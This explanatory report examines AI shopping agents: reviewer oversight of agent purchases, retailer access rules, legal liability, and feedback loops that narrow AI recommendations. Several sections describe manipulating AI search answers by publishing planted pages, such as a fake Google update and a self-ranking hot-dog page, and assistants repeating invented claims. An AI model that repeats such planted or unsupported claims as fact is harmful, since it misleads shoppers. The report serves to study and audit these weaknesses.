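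Some users of AI agents also switch approvals off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they may have moved from checking each action to watching for trouble. Watching for trouble is harder in shopping, where a single payment can complete the task.

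If the household's reviewer caught only 20% of errors when reviewing all 200 orders, the reviews would prevent $74 of losses and still cost $200. They would prevent $40 of losses on the ten non-refundable orders, compared with $100 if the reviewer checked only those ten and still caught half the errors. Adding reviews of cheap orders can therefore weaken the protection on expensive ones.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers have stopped paying attention. If the agent is right 90% of the time, a reviewer who catches half of the errors and never rejects a good order will approve 95% of orders, five percentage points fewer than a reviewer who approves everything. An auditor needs to measure the catch rate directly by inserting test orders with known faults, such as the wrong size or quantity, and making sure the system cancels any that the reviewer approves. With 100 test orders,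 a catch rate of 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The auditor should spread the test orders over several weeks and include different kinds of mistakes.

Some mistakes are hard to notice even with full attention. Most people in Salvi and colleagues' experiment with sponsored books missed the assistant's bias, and an approval screen gives a shopper even less information. Showing the best alternative the agent rejected, and why, would help, although the agent could describe that alternative unfairly.

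### Which agents retailers admit

An approval is useful only at shops that allow the agent, and retailers' rules vary widely. QVC lets agents complete purchases. Tapestry sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents away from its own checkout, and Amazon blocks outside agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). According to Constantin, United Airlines said in November that it would block agents from booking tickets.

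Walmart announced Agent Profiles on 21 October 2026 and planned to introduce them within a month. Customers register each AI agent as a separate profile in their Walmart account, so its purchases are listed separately from their own. They can approve every order or let the agent buy without approval up to a limit such as $50, $100 or $200, and can remove an agent whenever they like. Walmart likened this to letting a second person spend on a credit card account, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026). An auditor should check whether the limit applies to each order or to total spending, since an agent with a $200 limit per order could spend far more than $200 in a week.

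Walmart is also building a separate entrance for agents, the Walmart Agent Gateway, which will start as a test for companies and developers. The company says its ordinary website can be slow and error-prone for agents, according to EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026). Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) introduced new terms of use for agents.

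Home Depot will admit agents that identify both themselves and the customer they are acting for. In late October, PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) reported that the retailer was discussing with Meta how the Muse agent should do this. Requiring both identities could help the retailer trace a bad order, but it also prevents customers from using an agent to shop anonymously.

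These rules limit what an agent can buy for its user. If the best purifier is available only on Amazon, a blocked agent may buy a worse one elsewhere, even if it compares products perfectly. Amazon's block affects many shoppers. PYMNTS found that 59.7% of the most recent AI-assisted purchases ended on Amazon's own website. An auditor should record which shops refused the agent and whether the shopper found out before approving the order.

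### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of using its Comet browser to make purchases covertly on Amazon's site. Comet includes an assistant that can shop from the user's Amazon account. In March 2026 a district court issued a preliminary injunction barring the assistant from customers' accounts while the case continued.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned that order on 4 August. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal hacking law, which required it to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed its computers without permission. Comet runs on the shopper's computer. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions, but those servers never connect directly to Amazon's. The judges concluded that the shopper was accessing Amazon, using the assistant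 as a tool (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case went back to the district court, and no later ruling seems to have been reported by early December.

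The ruling doesn't require Amazon to allow agents on its site. Amazon can still set terms of service and use technical blocks. In September it began showing Muse users a notice that unauthorised agents break its conditions of use, The Straits Times reported. The ruling may also give less protection to agents that browse from their provider's servers, because the judges' reasoning depended on Comet running on the shopper's own machine.

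## Tracing a bad answer or purchase and deciding who pays

Suppose the article praising the Halden 3 also falsely claimed that it has a night mode, which dims the lights and slows the fan when the room goes dark. A shopper who asked an agent for a purifier with a night mode discovers the error when the $139 order arrives. To trace the claim, an investigator works backwards from the order record to the agent's log, the recommendation, the cited pages, the index entry and finally the author. The same records help to decide who bears the loss.

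### Working backwards from the order

The order record shows which product the shop sold and how the shop described it. If the shop's page didn't mention a night mode, the claim that the product had one came from somewhere else. The agent's log should show what the shopper asked for, which pages the agent opened and what it submitted. Logged actions are better evidence than the agent's explanation of its choice.

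The assistant's saved answer lists the pages it cited, but the claim may not be on any of them. Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Is Eating Itself & The SEO Industry Is The Source* reports that The New York Times commissioned an analysis of 4,326 test questions. Google's AI Overviews answered 91% correctly when they ran on Gemini 3. But for 56% of those correct answers, the linked pages didn't support the claim, up from 37% with Gemini 2. An investigator who can't find the night mode on the cited pages has to find out what else the assistant retrieved.

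Pages also change, but a web archive may hold copies of the article from before and after the order, which would show whether the claim was there at the time. The index entry would be better evidence, but the search company controls it, and Google stopped offering the public its cached copies in 2024.

| Record | Who holds it | How long they usually keep it | Who may demand it |
|---|---|---|---|
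| Order and payment | The shop, bank and card network | Years, mainly for tax and accounting (six years for UK companies) | The shopper, courts and regulators |
| Approval or mandate | The agent provider, shop or payment company | No common rule | Courts and regulators; banks if the payment scheme allows it |
| Conversation and agent log | The assistant or agent provider | Often until the user deletes it, then a few weeks | The user, under EU and UK data protection law; courts |
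| Retrieved pages and extracts | The assistant provider | Providers rarely say | Courts and regulators; vetted researchers in some EU cases |
| Cited page | The publisher, and sometimes a web archive | Until the publisher changes it; archives may keep copies indefinitely | Anyone can read it while it is online |
| Index entry | The search company | Probably until a later crawl replaces it | Courts and regulators |
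| Instructions and drafts behind the article | The seller or its marketing agency | No general rule | Courts and regulators |

The shopper should save the conversation and the cited pages immediately, then ask the provider for its records. Under EU and UK data protection law, companies normally have a month to answer, but they only have to hand over the shopper's personal data, which may not include the retrieved pages. The EU AI Act requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, but only for high-risk systems, which ordinary shopping agents are not. Courts can stop a company from deleting evidence. In The New York Times' copyright lawsuit, a US judge in 2025 temporarily ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted.

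With a full set of records, the investigator can find where the night mode first appeared. If it was on the specification sheet, the seller's staff probably made the mistake. If it first appeared in the article, the seller's model added it and nobody caught the error. If none of the retrieved pages mentioned it, the assistant added it.

The false claim may still not have caused the purchase. The investigator can test this by giving the same model the same pages 20 times with the claim and 20 times without it. If the model recommends the Halden 3 in 18 runs with the claim and 5 without it, the claim clearly affected the recommendation. If it does so in 18 runs with the claim and 17 without it, the model would probably have recommended the purifier anyway. The test requires the original extracts and model version, and the provider may have retired the model by the time anyone complains.

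### The Google update that never happened

In *The AI Slop Loop*, the search consultant Lily Ray describes asking Perplexity in September 2025 for the latest news about search engines. The answer was that Google had just released a "Perspective" update to its ranking system, which Ray knew was false. The answer cited two posts on marketing agencies' blogs, and Ray concluded that AI had written both. She posted about the error on X on 26 September, according to the marketing agency Stan Ventures.

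Perplexity could have caught the mistake by checking Google's published list of ranking updates. It may instead have relied on the fact that the two posts agreed. Ray suspects that one model invented the update and other sites' models copied it. If so, the second post added no evidence. She didn't establish which post came first, and only the agencies could show what instructions and sources their models had used.

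The error spread through retrieval. As Search Engine Journal points out, Perplexity could repeat the false posts without anyone retraining a model on them. In principle, the search company could fix the error quickly by dropping the two pages from its index. But other sites had already repeated the story, and Ray found that chatbots were still describing the update months later.

In January 2026 Ray published a fake article of her own about another Google update, supposedly approved between slices of leftover pizza. Google's AI Overviews repeated the claim within 24 hours. ChatGPT repeated it too, but added that it didn't match Google's official communications. A person can act on that caveat, but a buying agent may ignore it unless its developer has designed it to stop when a conflict is unresolved.

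Later, Ray asked one of ChatGPT's paid models about a genuine update. The model limited some of its searches to the sites of two known specialists, which she thought produced a better answer. A shopping assistant could similarly limit searches to manufacturers' manuals and independent testing labs, although smaller reviewers might then struggle to appear.

### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a page for his own website that ranked technology journalists by how well they eat hot dogs. He put himself first, based on a South Dakota contest he had made up. Within a day, Google's AI answers and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, as he told Scientific American in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, but Anthropic's Claude was not.

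This answer can be traced in one step because its only source was a page by Germain, the person it praised. An assistant could catch this by requiring confirmation from a source with a different owner. No other page contradicted Germain's because hardly anyone had ever searched for the topic, as Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* noted. Google told the BBC that such "data voids" can lower the quality of results and that it was working to stop AI Overviews from appearing for them.

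A rule requiring two owners wouldn't catch the Halden 3's seller, whose listing and advice site appear to belong to different companies. An investigator would have to look for hidden links between the two, such as the shared advertising account that He and Govindan found behind eighteen machine-written sites.

Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, then published a page that listed herself first, but the assistant she tested still named Germain. He guesses this was mainly because several blogs and his own BBC article had repeated his claim by then, although the BBC article said it was false. That possibility is a good reason to check whether each source supports or debunks a claim before counting the sources.

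Germain also said that ChatGPT cites companies' self-ranking lists in about 44% of cases when people ask for the best of something. The figure seems to come from a study by the marketing software company Ahrefs. But Search Engine Journal reports that "best" lists of every kind made up nearly 44% of the more than 26,000 cited pages in that study, and only some of those lists ranked their own publisher first.

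### Fake songs with fake listeners

*United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), a US Department of Justice indictment, alleges that Smith, a musician in North Carolina, bought hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs, uploaded them to services such as Spotify and Apple Music, and had automated accounts play them billions of times. He collected more than $10 million in royalties. Royalties come from a shared pool, so his share reduced what musicians with real listeners received.

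In an email from 2017, before he turned to AI music, Smith worked out what the accounts could earn:

52 cloud accounts × 20 listener accounts × 636 songs a day = 661,440 plays a day

At half a cent per play, that came to about $3,300 a day, or $1.2 million a year. A single song with that many plays would attract attention, but spread evenly over 100,000 songs, they would come to fewer than seven plays per song a day. AI made this possible by supplying thousands of new songs a week.

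Several companies noticed the abuse. In March 2018 a distributor warned Smith about one song, and in October, after several streaming services had reported abuse, it said it would remove his releases. A streaming service reached the same conclusion in March 2019. The Mechanical Licensing Collective, which pays songwriters' royalties, stopped paying him in spring 2023. Each time, Smith or his representatives denied everything. He worked with at least three distributors, so losing one didn't end the scheme.

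Checking accounts for implausible listening could have worked better than counting plays per song. An account that played 636 songs in a day, at about two and a quarter minutes each, would have to run for about 24 hours. Smith made the accounts hard to connect by using false names, private networks that hid their location, and debit cards in the names of invented employees. The card company could see that one customer had ordered all the cards, but it and the streaming services would have had to combine their records to connect that customer to the plays.

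Smith pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026, and a federal judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison on 6 October, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Prosecutors had wanted closer to four years, Cooke reports in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (2026). The Music Network reports that Smith had also agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64. Because he pleaded guilty, no trial tested the details in the indictment.

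### Returning the purifier or disputing the payment

For the shopper with the Halden 3, a return may be the easiest remedy. Buyers in the UK and EU can cancel most online orders within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, though they may have to pay the return postage. Using an agent shouldn't remove that right. According to Linklaters' *Custobots and consumer law*, the UK regulator's starting point is that consumer law applies whether a person makes a decision or delegates it to a bot. The US has no general right to return online purchases, so a shopper there would depend largely on the shop's policy.

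If the shop refuses, the shopper can ask the card issuer to reverse the payment. Under US federal law, a credit card holder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use, which means use that doesn't benefit the cardholder, by someone without actual, implied or apparent authority. This probably covers purchases by a thief who hijacks an agent. The law is less clear if the shopper's own agent spends $190 despite a $150 limit, because the shop could argue that a valid payment credential gave the agent apparent authority.

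US rules for debit cards generally don't treat a payment as unauthorised if the customer gave the card or login to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. Courts don't appear to have decided whether a software agent counts as a person under this rule.

Another difficulty is that a bank may see what the agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. Bankers discussed this problem at a November conference, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). A signed mandate would help if the bank received it. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) calls the current legal protections for agents' mistakes "murky".

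The $139 order was within the shopper's limit, so the shopper would have to argue that the purifier wasn't as described. The shop could reply that its own page never promised a night mode, and the dispute might well fail. UK law makes a credit card issuer share the supplier's liability for misrepresentation or breach of contract on items priced above £100 and up to £30,000, but the shopper would still have to prove that the shop was liable.

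Tracing the article to its author could help with that. UK and EU law can hold a shop to public claims by a product's manufacturer, unless the shop didn't know about the claim and couldn't reasonably have known. If the Halden 3's manufacturer secretly runs the advice site, the article is the manufacturer's own claim. But because the manufacturer hid its role, the shop can more easily say that it had no way of knowing.

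### Whether the agent's order binds the shopper

In most cases, the shopper probably can't get out of the contract just because software placed the order. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most US states have adopted, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. Federal law also requires that the agent's action be legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

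That condition is easy to meet when the shopper approves the cart. A purchase the agent makes within limits the shopper set should usually meet it too, even if the agent chooses badly. An order outside those limits is harder to judge. A court could hold the shopper to it because the shop had no way of knowing about the limits, or cancel it because the shopper never agreed to such a purchase. If the shop had received the limits and ignored them, its case would be much weaker.

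In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the appeals court treated the shopping assistant as the shopper's tool. That supports attributing the assistant's orders to the shopper, but the court was interpreting a hacking law and didn't decide who must pay for a mistaken order.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal held a cryptocurrency exchange to trades that its customer's program had made at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether the customer had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the software. The program was deterministic, meaning it always did the same thing with the same input. The court's reasoning may not work for a shopping agent, because the agent can choose differently each time and its developer may know nothing about the order.

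### Who answers for false claims

A seller can't avoid liability by blaming its model. Consumer law in the US, UK and EU prohibits misleading claims about products, even when software wrote them. Enforcement is difficult because few people will sue over a $139 purifier. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims, but shoppers can't sue under the federal act it enforces and usually have to rely on state law.

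In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without first going to court. From April to mid-October 2026, it imposed fines of over £11.8 million and ordered more than £2.3 million in redress for consumers, according to *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026).

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is an early case about a company's own chatbot. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after a grandmother's death, that passengers could claim a reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket. Moffatt kept a screenshot of the conversation. Another page on Air Canada's site contradicted this advice. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the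 chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a company that gave customers false information about its own fares. The shopper's complaint about the Halden 3 may instead be against an assistant that repeated another company's claim about another company's product.

The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) takes the same approach as the tribunal. Under this guidance, a business is responsible for its AI agent's actions as it would be for an employee's, even if another company built the agent. The guidance also states that services using an agent to find deals should disclose how much of the market they searched, how they rank the results and any links with suppliers. It isn't legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026)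 notes, but it indicates how the CMA is likely to apply the law.

That guidance mainly concerns agents that businesses use to serve customers. The CMA (2026) addressed agents that act for consumers when Meta launched its Muse agent in the UK on 24 November. It said a supplier's terms on who is responsible when something goes wrong shouldn't surprise users. Meta had already made its terms fairer after talks with the regulator. The CMA didn't say which terms Meta had changed, so we can't tell from the announcement whether Meta would refund someone whose agent bought the wrong purifier.

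Other UK regulators are applying existing rules too. *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), a joint statement by four of them, outlines how current law covers personal agents. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that, six days after Muse's launch, the Financial Conduct Authority said agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

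In the US, a provider might try to rely on Section 230, a law that generally protects online services from liability for content that others supply. Germain argued in his Scientific American interview that this protection may not apply when an AI company answers users directly. An answer that copies the seller's false claim is harder to classify than one the model invented, because the claim came from someone else. The question remains largely untested for product recommendations.

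### The EU's new product liability rules

A new EU Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, whether or not they were careless. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to bring the directive into national law, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after that date.

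The new rules wouldn't compensate the shopper for the missing night mode. They cover injury, damage to other property and loss of personal data files, but not the cost of the faulty product itself or purely financial losses. But if the Halden 3 overheated and burned the shopper's floor, they could claim for the damage from the manufacturer.

The shopper might also have a claim against the company behind the assistant that recommended the product, but this is much less certain. The assistant is software, but the directive's introduction says that information is not a product. A court would have to decide whether a dangerous recommendation is a defect in the software or only bad information. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by careless use of AI.

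The directive could still help claimants obtain evidence in the cases it covers. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose the evidence it holds. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. A provider that deletes its agent's logs after a few weeks could therefore find it harder to defend itself.

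## Testing whether the loop narrows its own results

The chain that spreads a false claim can also spread one version of an answer. An assistant asked for the best air purifiers could give any of several plausible lists. If someone publishes its list as an article and the assistant later retrieves that article, the assistant is more likely to give a similar list again. Researchers have repeatedly produced this narrowing of results in simulations, but nobody has demonstrated it in a live assistant.

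### How an answer becomes a source

Druck and Smith explain the effect with a die. A fair die is equally likely to land on any number, but ten rolls might not include a 2. If someone then reweighted the die to match those ten rolls, it could never land on 2 again.

Losing a number this way is normal, since about 73% of sets of ten rolls are missing at least one of the six. Two rolls of a fair die match 17% of the time. If someone reweighted the die after every ten rolls to match how often each number had just come up, the average chance of a match would rise to 25% after the first reweighting and 71% after the tenth, even though the process doesn't favour any particular number.

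The same could happen to products. Suppose an assistant mentions the Halden 3 in two of ten answers and a rival in eight. An article based on one of those answers will probably leave out the Halden 3, and the assistant will then be less likely to mention it. If the article happens to include the Halden 3, the assistant will be more likely to mention it.

Model collapse is a related effect that works through training. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues showed that language models retrained on their own output lose variety and eventually produce text unlike the original data. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) summarises the three sources of error that cause model collapse: a finite sample misses rare cases, a model may lack the capacity to represent all the data, and training may not find the best fit.

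The retrieval loop needs no retraining, so it can start as soon as a search system indexes the article. Because an assistant reads only a few pages per answer, one article has far more weight than it would in a training set. But the effect should be easier to reverse, because the operator can remove pages from an index without training a new model.

A loop like this can look like an improvement at first. *Spiral of Silence* (2024), an earlier simulation, found that adding a little model-written text generally helped a search system find correct answers.

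### Running the test

An auditor can test a model for this effect without publishing anything online:

1. Ask a live assistant a question and save the pages it cites.
2. Give the model those pages in random order, without their addresses, and generate ten answers.
3. Have the model expand one answer into an article without changing what it recommends.
4. Add the article to the pool of saved pages.
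5. Search the pool for the most relevant passages, generate ten new answers from them, and repeat from step 3.

The auditor also needs a control run without self-written articles, which are articles the model bases on its own answers. Druck and Smith ran this control and saw only the usual random variation. A second control, in which a person or a different model writes each new article, would help the auditor tell whether the narrowing requires self-written articles or whether any page that answers the question directly would cause it.

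Druck and Smith ran this design and two simpler ones. In one, they replaced a single original page with a self-written article in each round. In the other, they replaced every page at once. They counted a comparison question as collapsed when all ten answers named exactly the same products, people or places. They counted an advice question as collapsed when GPT-5.2 compared ten pairs of answers and judged that both answers in every pair said the same thing.

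The table shows the share of questions that were collapsed in the first round, before any self-written articles, and in the last.

| Design | Model | Comparison questions | Advice questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace every page | GPT-5.2 Chat | 3% → 88% | 30% → 91% |
| Replace one page per round | GPT-5.2 Chat | 3% → 88% | 21% → 95% |
| Replace one page per round | Gemini 3 Pro | 3% → 80% | 7% → 69% |
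| Replace one page per round | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% → 92% | 11% → 98% |
| Add articles and search | GPT-5.2 Chat | 2% → 77% | 32% → 75% |
| Add articles and search, more questions | GPT-5.2 | 7% → 74% | 8% → 83% |

Overall, 79.6% of the 1,528 simulations ended in collapse. The search design is the most realistic because the original pages stay in the pool and compete with the new articles, but 77% of comparison questions still collapsed in its first set of runs. In the larger set, the software stopped a run once the answers matched for four rounds in a row, so it couldn't detect a later recovery. The smaller set had no such rule and gave similar results.

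When one self-written article replaced one of the original pages, the share of collapsed comparison questions rose from 3% to 23% by the second round. Replacing every page raised it only slightly more, to 29%.

Which answers survived depended partly on luck. When asked for the best streamers on the video site Twitch, GPT-5.2 gave varied lists at first, but by the fifth round each streamer appeared in either all ten answers or none. Druck and Smith ran this question nine times and ended up with different streamers each time. In another run, the video game Half-Life appeared in all of the first ten answers about the best games ever made, but in none of the last ten.

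Products that started with few mentions were the most likely to disappear, but 7% to 10% of those named in every first-round answer also dropped out. When the first answers to a question named more distinct items, later answers were somewhat less likely to collapse.

### Why models cite their own articles so often

In the second round, when one self-written article competed with the remaining original pages, models cited that article 38.9% of the time. They cited machine-written originals 9.4% of the time and human-written ones 7.4%, so being machine-written made little difference by itself.

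The self-written articles were also better in some ways, particularly at answering the question directly. To account for this, Druck and Smith had GPT-5.2 score every page, then compared only those with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance. The model cited 38.2% of the 75 self-written articles in this group and 13.3% of the 118 originals. In a regression that adjusted for eight quality scores, self-authorship still added 26 percentage points to the citation rate (95% interval 23 to 29).

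These controls don't prove that the model recognises or prefers its own writing. The model based each article on an answer it had given after reading much the same pages, so the article is already likely to agree with its next answer. Żatuchin raises this problem with an earlier experiment, in which a model's own text also restated what the model already tended to say.

Whether a model favours machine-written passages also depends on how they were produced. *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on factual questions, using pairs of passages. Neither model generally favoured its own rewrites of human-written passages. But when passages were generated directly from the question and its answer, GPT-3.5 favoured them 86% of the time on one dataset and 75% on the other, while Llama 2 favoured them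 38% and 57% of the time. Each figure comes from only 100 passages, and both models are old. Still, Druck and Smith's articles were also generated from a question and an answer, so a close fit to the question may explain part of their result.

The remedy depends on the cause. If a model prefers its own style, an operator could have a different model read the pages. If it prefers pages that agree with its own answers, it could also favor an article written by a person who asked ChatGPT for a list, and an AI detector wouldn't flag that article. To find out which preference a model has, an auditor could have two models each write one article supporting its own answer and one supporting the other's, then compare how often each model cites each of the four articles.

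### What the simulations leave out

No new human-written pages enter these simulations, whereas on the real web reviewers keep testing purifiers and shops keep adding products. In the search design, if a question starts with ten original pages, self-written articles make up about three-quarters of the pool by the thirtieth and last round.

New material can greatly limit the narrowing. If five of every ten rolls came from a fair die, the chance that two rolls of the reweighted die match would settle at about 27% instead of climbing towards 100%. With one fair roll in ten, it would settle at about 46%. These figures assume that old and new rolls count equally. Results would narrow further if the model cited its own articles more often, and new human-written pages help only if the assistant retrieves them.

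It's also unknown how many pages on the live web are self-written in this sense. About 43% of ChatGPT's references in Druck and Smith's June sample were machine-written, but that includes text from other models and articles unrelated to ChatGPT's earlier answers. A high machine-written share doesn't cause collapse by itself. In the runs that replaced one page at a time, nearly 40% of the original pages for comparison questions were machine-written, but only 3% of those questions had collapsed at the start.

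Druck and Smith's employer, Graphite, sells advice on visibility in AI search, so it stands to gain from attention to the subject. It has published the raw data, so others can check the results. Axios asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the research, and both said they were always improving their systems. In the replies Axios reported, neither company mentioned a test for this loop.

Some convergence is desirable. Everyone who asks when a shop closes should get the same answer, which is why Druck and Smith left out factual questions. Ten answers about purifiers might also agree because one model is the best buy. But if a process were finding the best answer, it should reach the same one each time, and the nine Twitch runs did not all reach the same answer.

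Using several models may not prevent this narrowing if they all read the same pages. In *LLM Web Dynamics*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) gave three small models from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral a shared pool of 20 posts about cryptocurrency. In each of 60 rounds, each model read a random half of the pool, answered a question about Bitcoin's future and added one answer to the pool. The distance between the models' average answers, measured with embeddings, fell from about 20 to 5. By the end, all three predicted growing adoption in almost the same words.

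This evidence is weaker than Druck and Smith's because it covers only one question and the models drew posts at random instead of searching for them. The number of posts each model read also grew from ten to about a hundred, which could make the answers more alike even if people had written every post. Wang and colleagues could check this by repeating the experiment with only human-written posts added to the pool.

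### What live assistants have done so far

Live assistants still give varied answers. Search Engine Land reported an experiment in which 600 volunteers ran 12 prompts through ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI nearly 3,000 times. The chance of getting the same list of brands or products twice was less than one in 100. This is far from collapse as Druck and Smith define it.

Later in 2026, *Ask Again* compared hundreds of thousands of pairs of repeated answers from each of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. At most 0.062% of the pairs matched word for word. This is weaker evidence of variety, because two answers can recommend the same products in different words.

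Neither study shows whether variety is falling. Testing that requires asking the same questions at different times. In *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, Żatuchin (2026) asked three systems the same 250 questions in February and September, covering business software, consulting, financial technology, online shopping and health technology. The brands' shares of recommendations barely changed, with a correlation of 0.994 between the two dates. Recommendations also did not become more concentrated. The average Gini coefficient, which is zero when all brands appear equally often, went from 0.303 to 0.297.

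This result is less reassuring than it looks because two of the three systems, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, answered without searching the web. New articles couldn't have affected them unless the companies had retrained the models. Only Perplexity's system searched, and its answers changed the most. It named the same top brand in both months for 74% of questions, compared with 86% for GPT-5.2 and 92% for Gemini. Perplexity's answers had also become about a third shorter, so some of the change may be unrelated to the pages it found. Żatuchin also tested all three systems through APIs, not their consumer apps.

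The pages that assistants cite change quickly. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) found that about two-thirds of the cited addresses changed between 5 and 6 June across 41 combinations of question and assistant. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) collected citations for 90 days and compared the pattern of cited pages within each website from one fortnight to another. After two weeks, the patterns shared 40% of their variation for ChatGPT, 47% for Gemini and 22% for Perplexity. After ten weeks, the figures were 14%, 29% and zero.

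The assistants' sources can change over time, but new pages can repeat old recommendations. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) ran the same searches about two months apart and found that the sources changed considerably while the topics covered stayed largely the same. An auditor who counted new web addresses could therefore mistake forty rewritten purifier articles for a more varied set of sources.

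A direct way to test this would be to ask an assistant the same shopping questions every month, through its consumer interface with web search on, and compare how varied the recommended products are from month to month. Asking 50 questions ten times each would take only 500 answers a month. No published study appears to have done this for long enough to detect the loop.

### From recommendations to sales

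A second loop could run through sales. A recommendation leads to purchases, which bring reviews and a higher best-seller rank, and these make another recommendation more likely. This loop doesn't require anyone to publish an assistant's answer.

Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, tested one part of the loop with 19,200 answers to Italian questions about insurance, travel, sport, and fashion and beauty. They measured a brand's popularity by how often people in Italy searched for its name on Google. Depending on the assistant, the most popular fifth of brands received between 1.4 and 2.8 times the average number of mentions or citations.

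Web search didn't weaken this pattern. A brand that people searched for ten times as often on Google appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred without web search and 0.89 more with it. One reason may be that models sometimes search for brands from their training data. In travel, 45% of the most popular brands that GPT-5.5 mentioned were in its first search query, before it had read any results, compared with 7% of the least popular brands.

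Popular brands may get more mentions because they are better. To test the effect of the name alone, Monaco and colleagues had four models rank five product pages and changed only the names on one of them. With an invented brand and product name, the page ranked 0.44 places lower on average than with its real names. But when they used the names of two other real brands, the page did not rank significantly higher with the better-known one. This suggests that brands new to the models are at a disadvantage, which would hurt a new company like the Halden 3's maker. It doesn't show that a known brand's advantage keeps growing as it becomes more popular.

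Details about the shopper may weaken the link between popularity and mentions. The link was about a fifth weaker when the researchers added a short description of a buyer who wanted to spend as little as possible.

Whether sales become more concentrated depends on how strongly assistants respond to popularity. Suppose two purifiers have 55% and 45% of sales, and every shopper follows the assistant. If the assistant recommends each in proportion to its sales, the average split stays the same. If it exaggerates the leader's advantage by squaring the ratio of their sales, the leader's share rises to 60%, then 69%, then 83% over three rounds. Druck and Smith found some exaggeration of this kind. Once about five of the ten pages a model read mentioned a product, nearly every answer mentioned it.

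Simulations of ordinary recommendation software also suggest that a shopper's own purchases can be a misleading measure of narrowing. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) found that individuals bought a wider range of products while total demand became more concentrated. Suppose ten households spend the same amount, each on a different brand, and recommendations then lead nine of them to spend half their money on the tenth household's brand. Those nine now buy two brands instead of one, but the tenth household's brand has risen from 10% to 55% of total spending.

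| Link in the loop | Best evidence | Measured or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| An answer becomes a new article | Individual cases, such as the false Google update that Ray traced | Measured in isolated cases; frequency unknown |
| A self-written article makes the same answer likelier | Druck and Smith | Measured in simulations only |
| Popular brands get more mentions | Monaco and colleagues | Measured as a correlation, through APIs |
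| A recommendation leads to a store visit | Iannelli and Ai's consumer panel | Measured for page views, not purchases |
| Better ratings lead a buying agent to choose a product | Allouah and colleagues | Measured in a mock shop |
| An agent's purchases improve later ratings or rankings | No direct test | Inferred from how shops rank best-sellers and collect reviews |
| The whole loop concentrates sales | Simulations of other recommendation software | Inferred for AI assistants |

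The loop through sales is probably weak for now. Assistants bring in only a small share of retailers' traffic, so most sales and reviews come from people who found the product some other way. The loop could strengthen as more purchases go through agents, especially if many of those agents run on the same few models.

### What an operator could monitor

An assistant's operator could track the variety of its answers by asking a fixed set of questions many times each month. It would record which product came first and convert the results into an effective number of products:

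effective number = 1 / sum of the squared shares

Suppose four purifiers come first in 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of answers. The squared shares add up to 0.30, so the effective number is 1/0.30, or about 3.3. If two purifiers later take 80% and 20%, it falls to about 1.5. A drop can have a legitimate cause, such as an excellent new purifier, so the operator should check whether prices, test results or the products on sale have changed. The operator should also keep questions with one correct answer separate.

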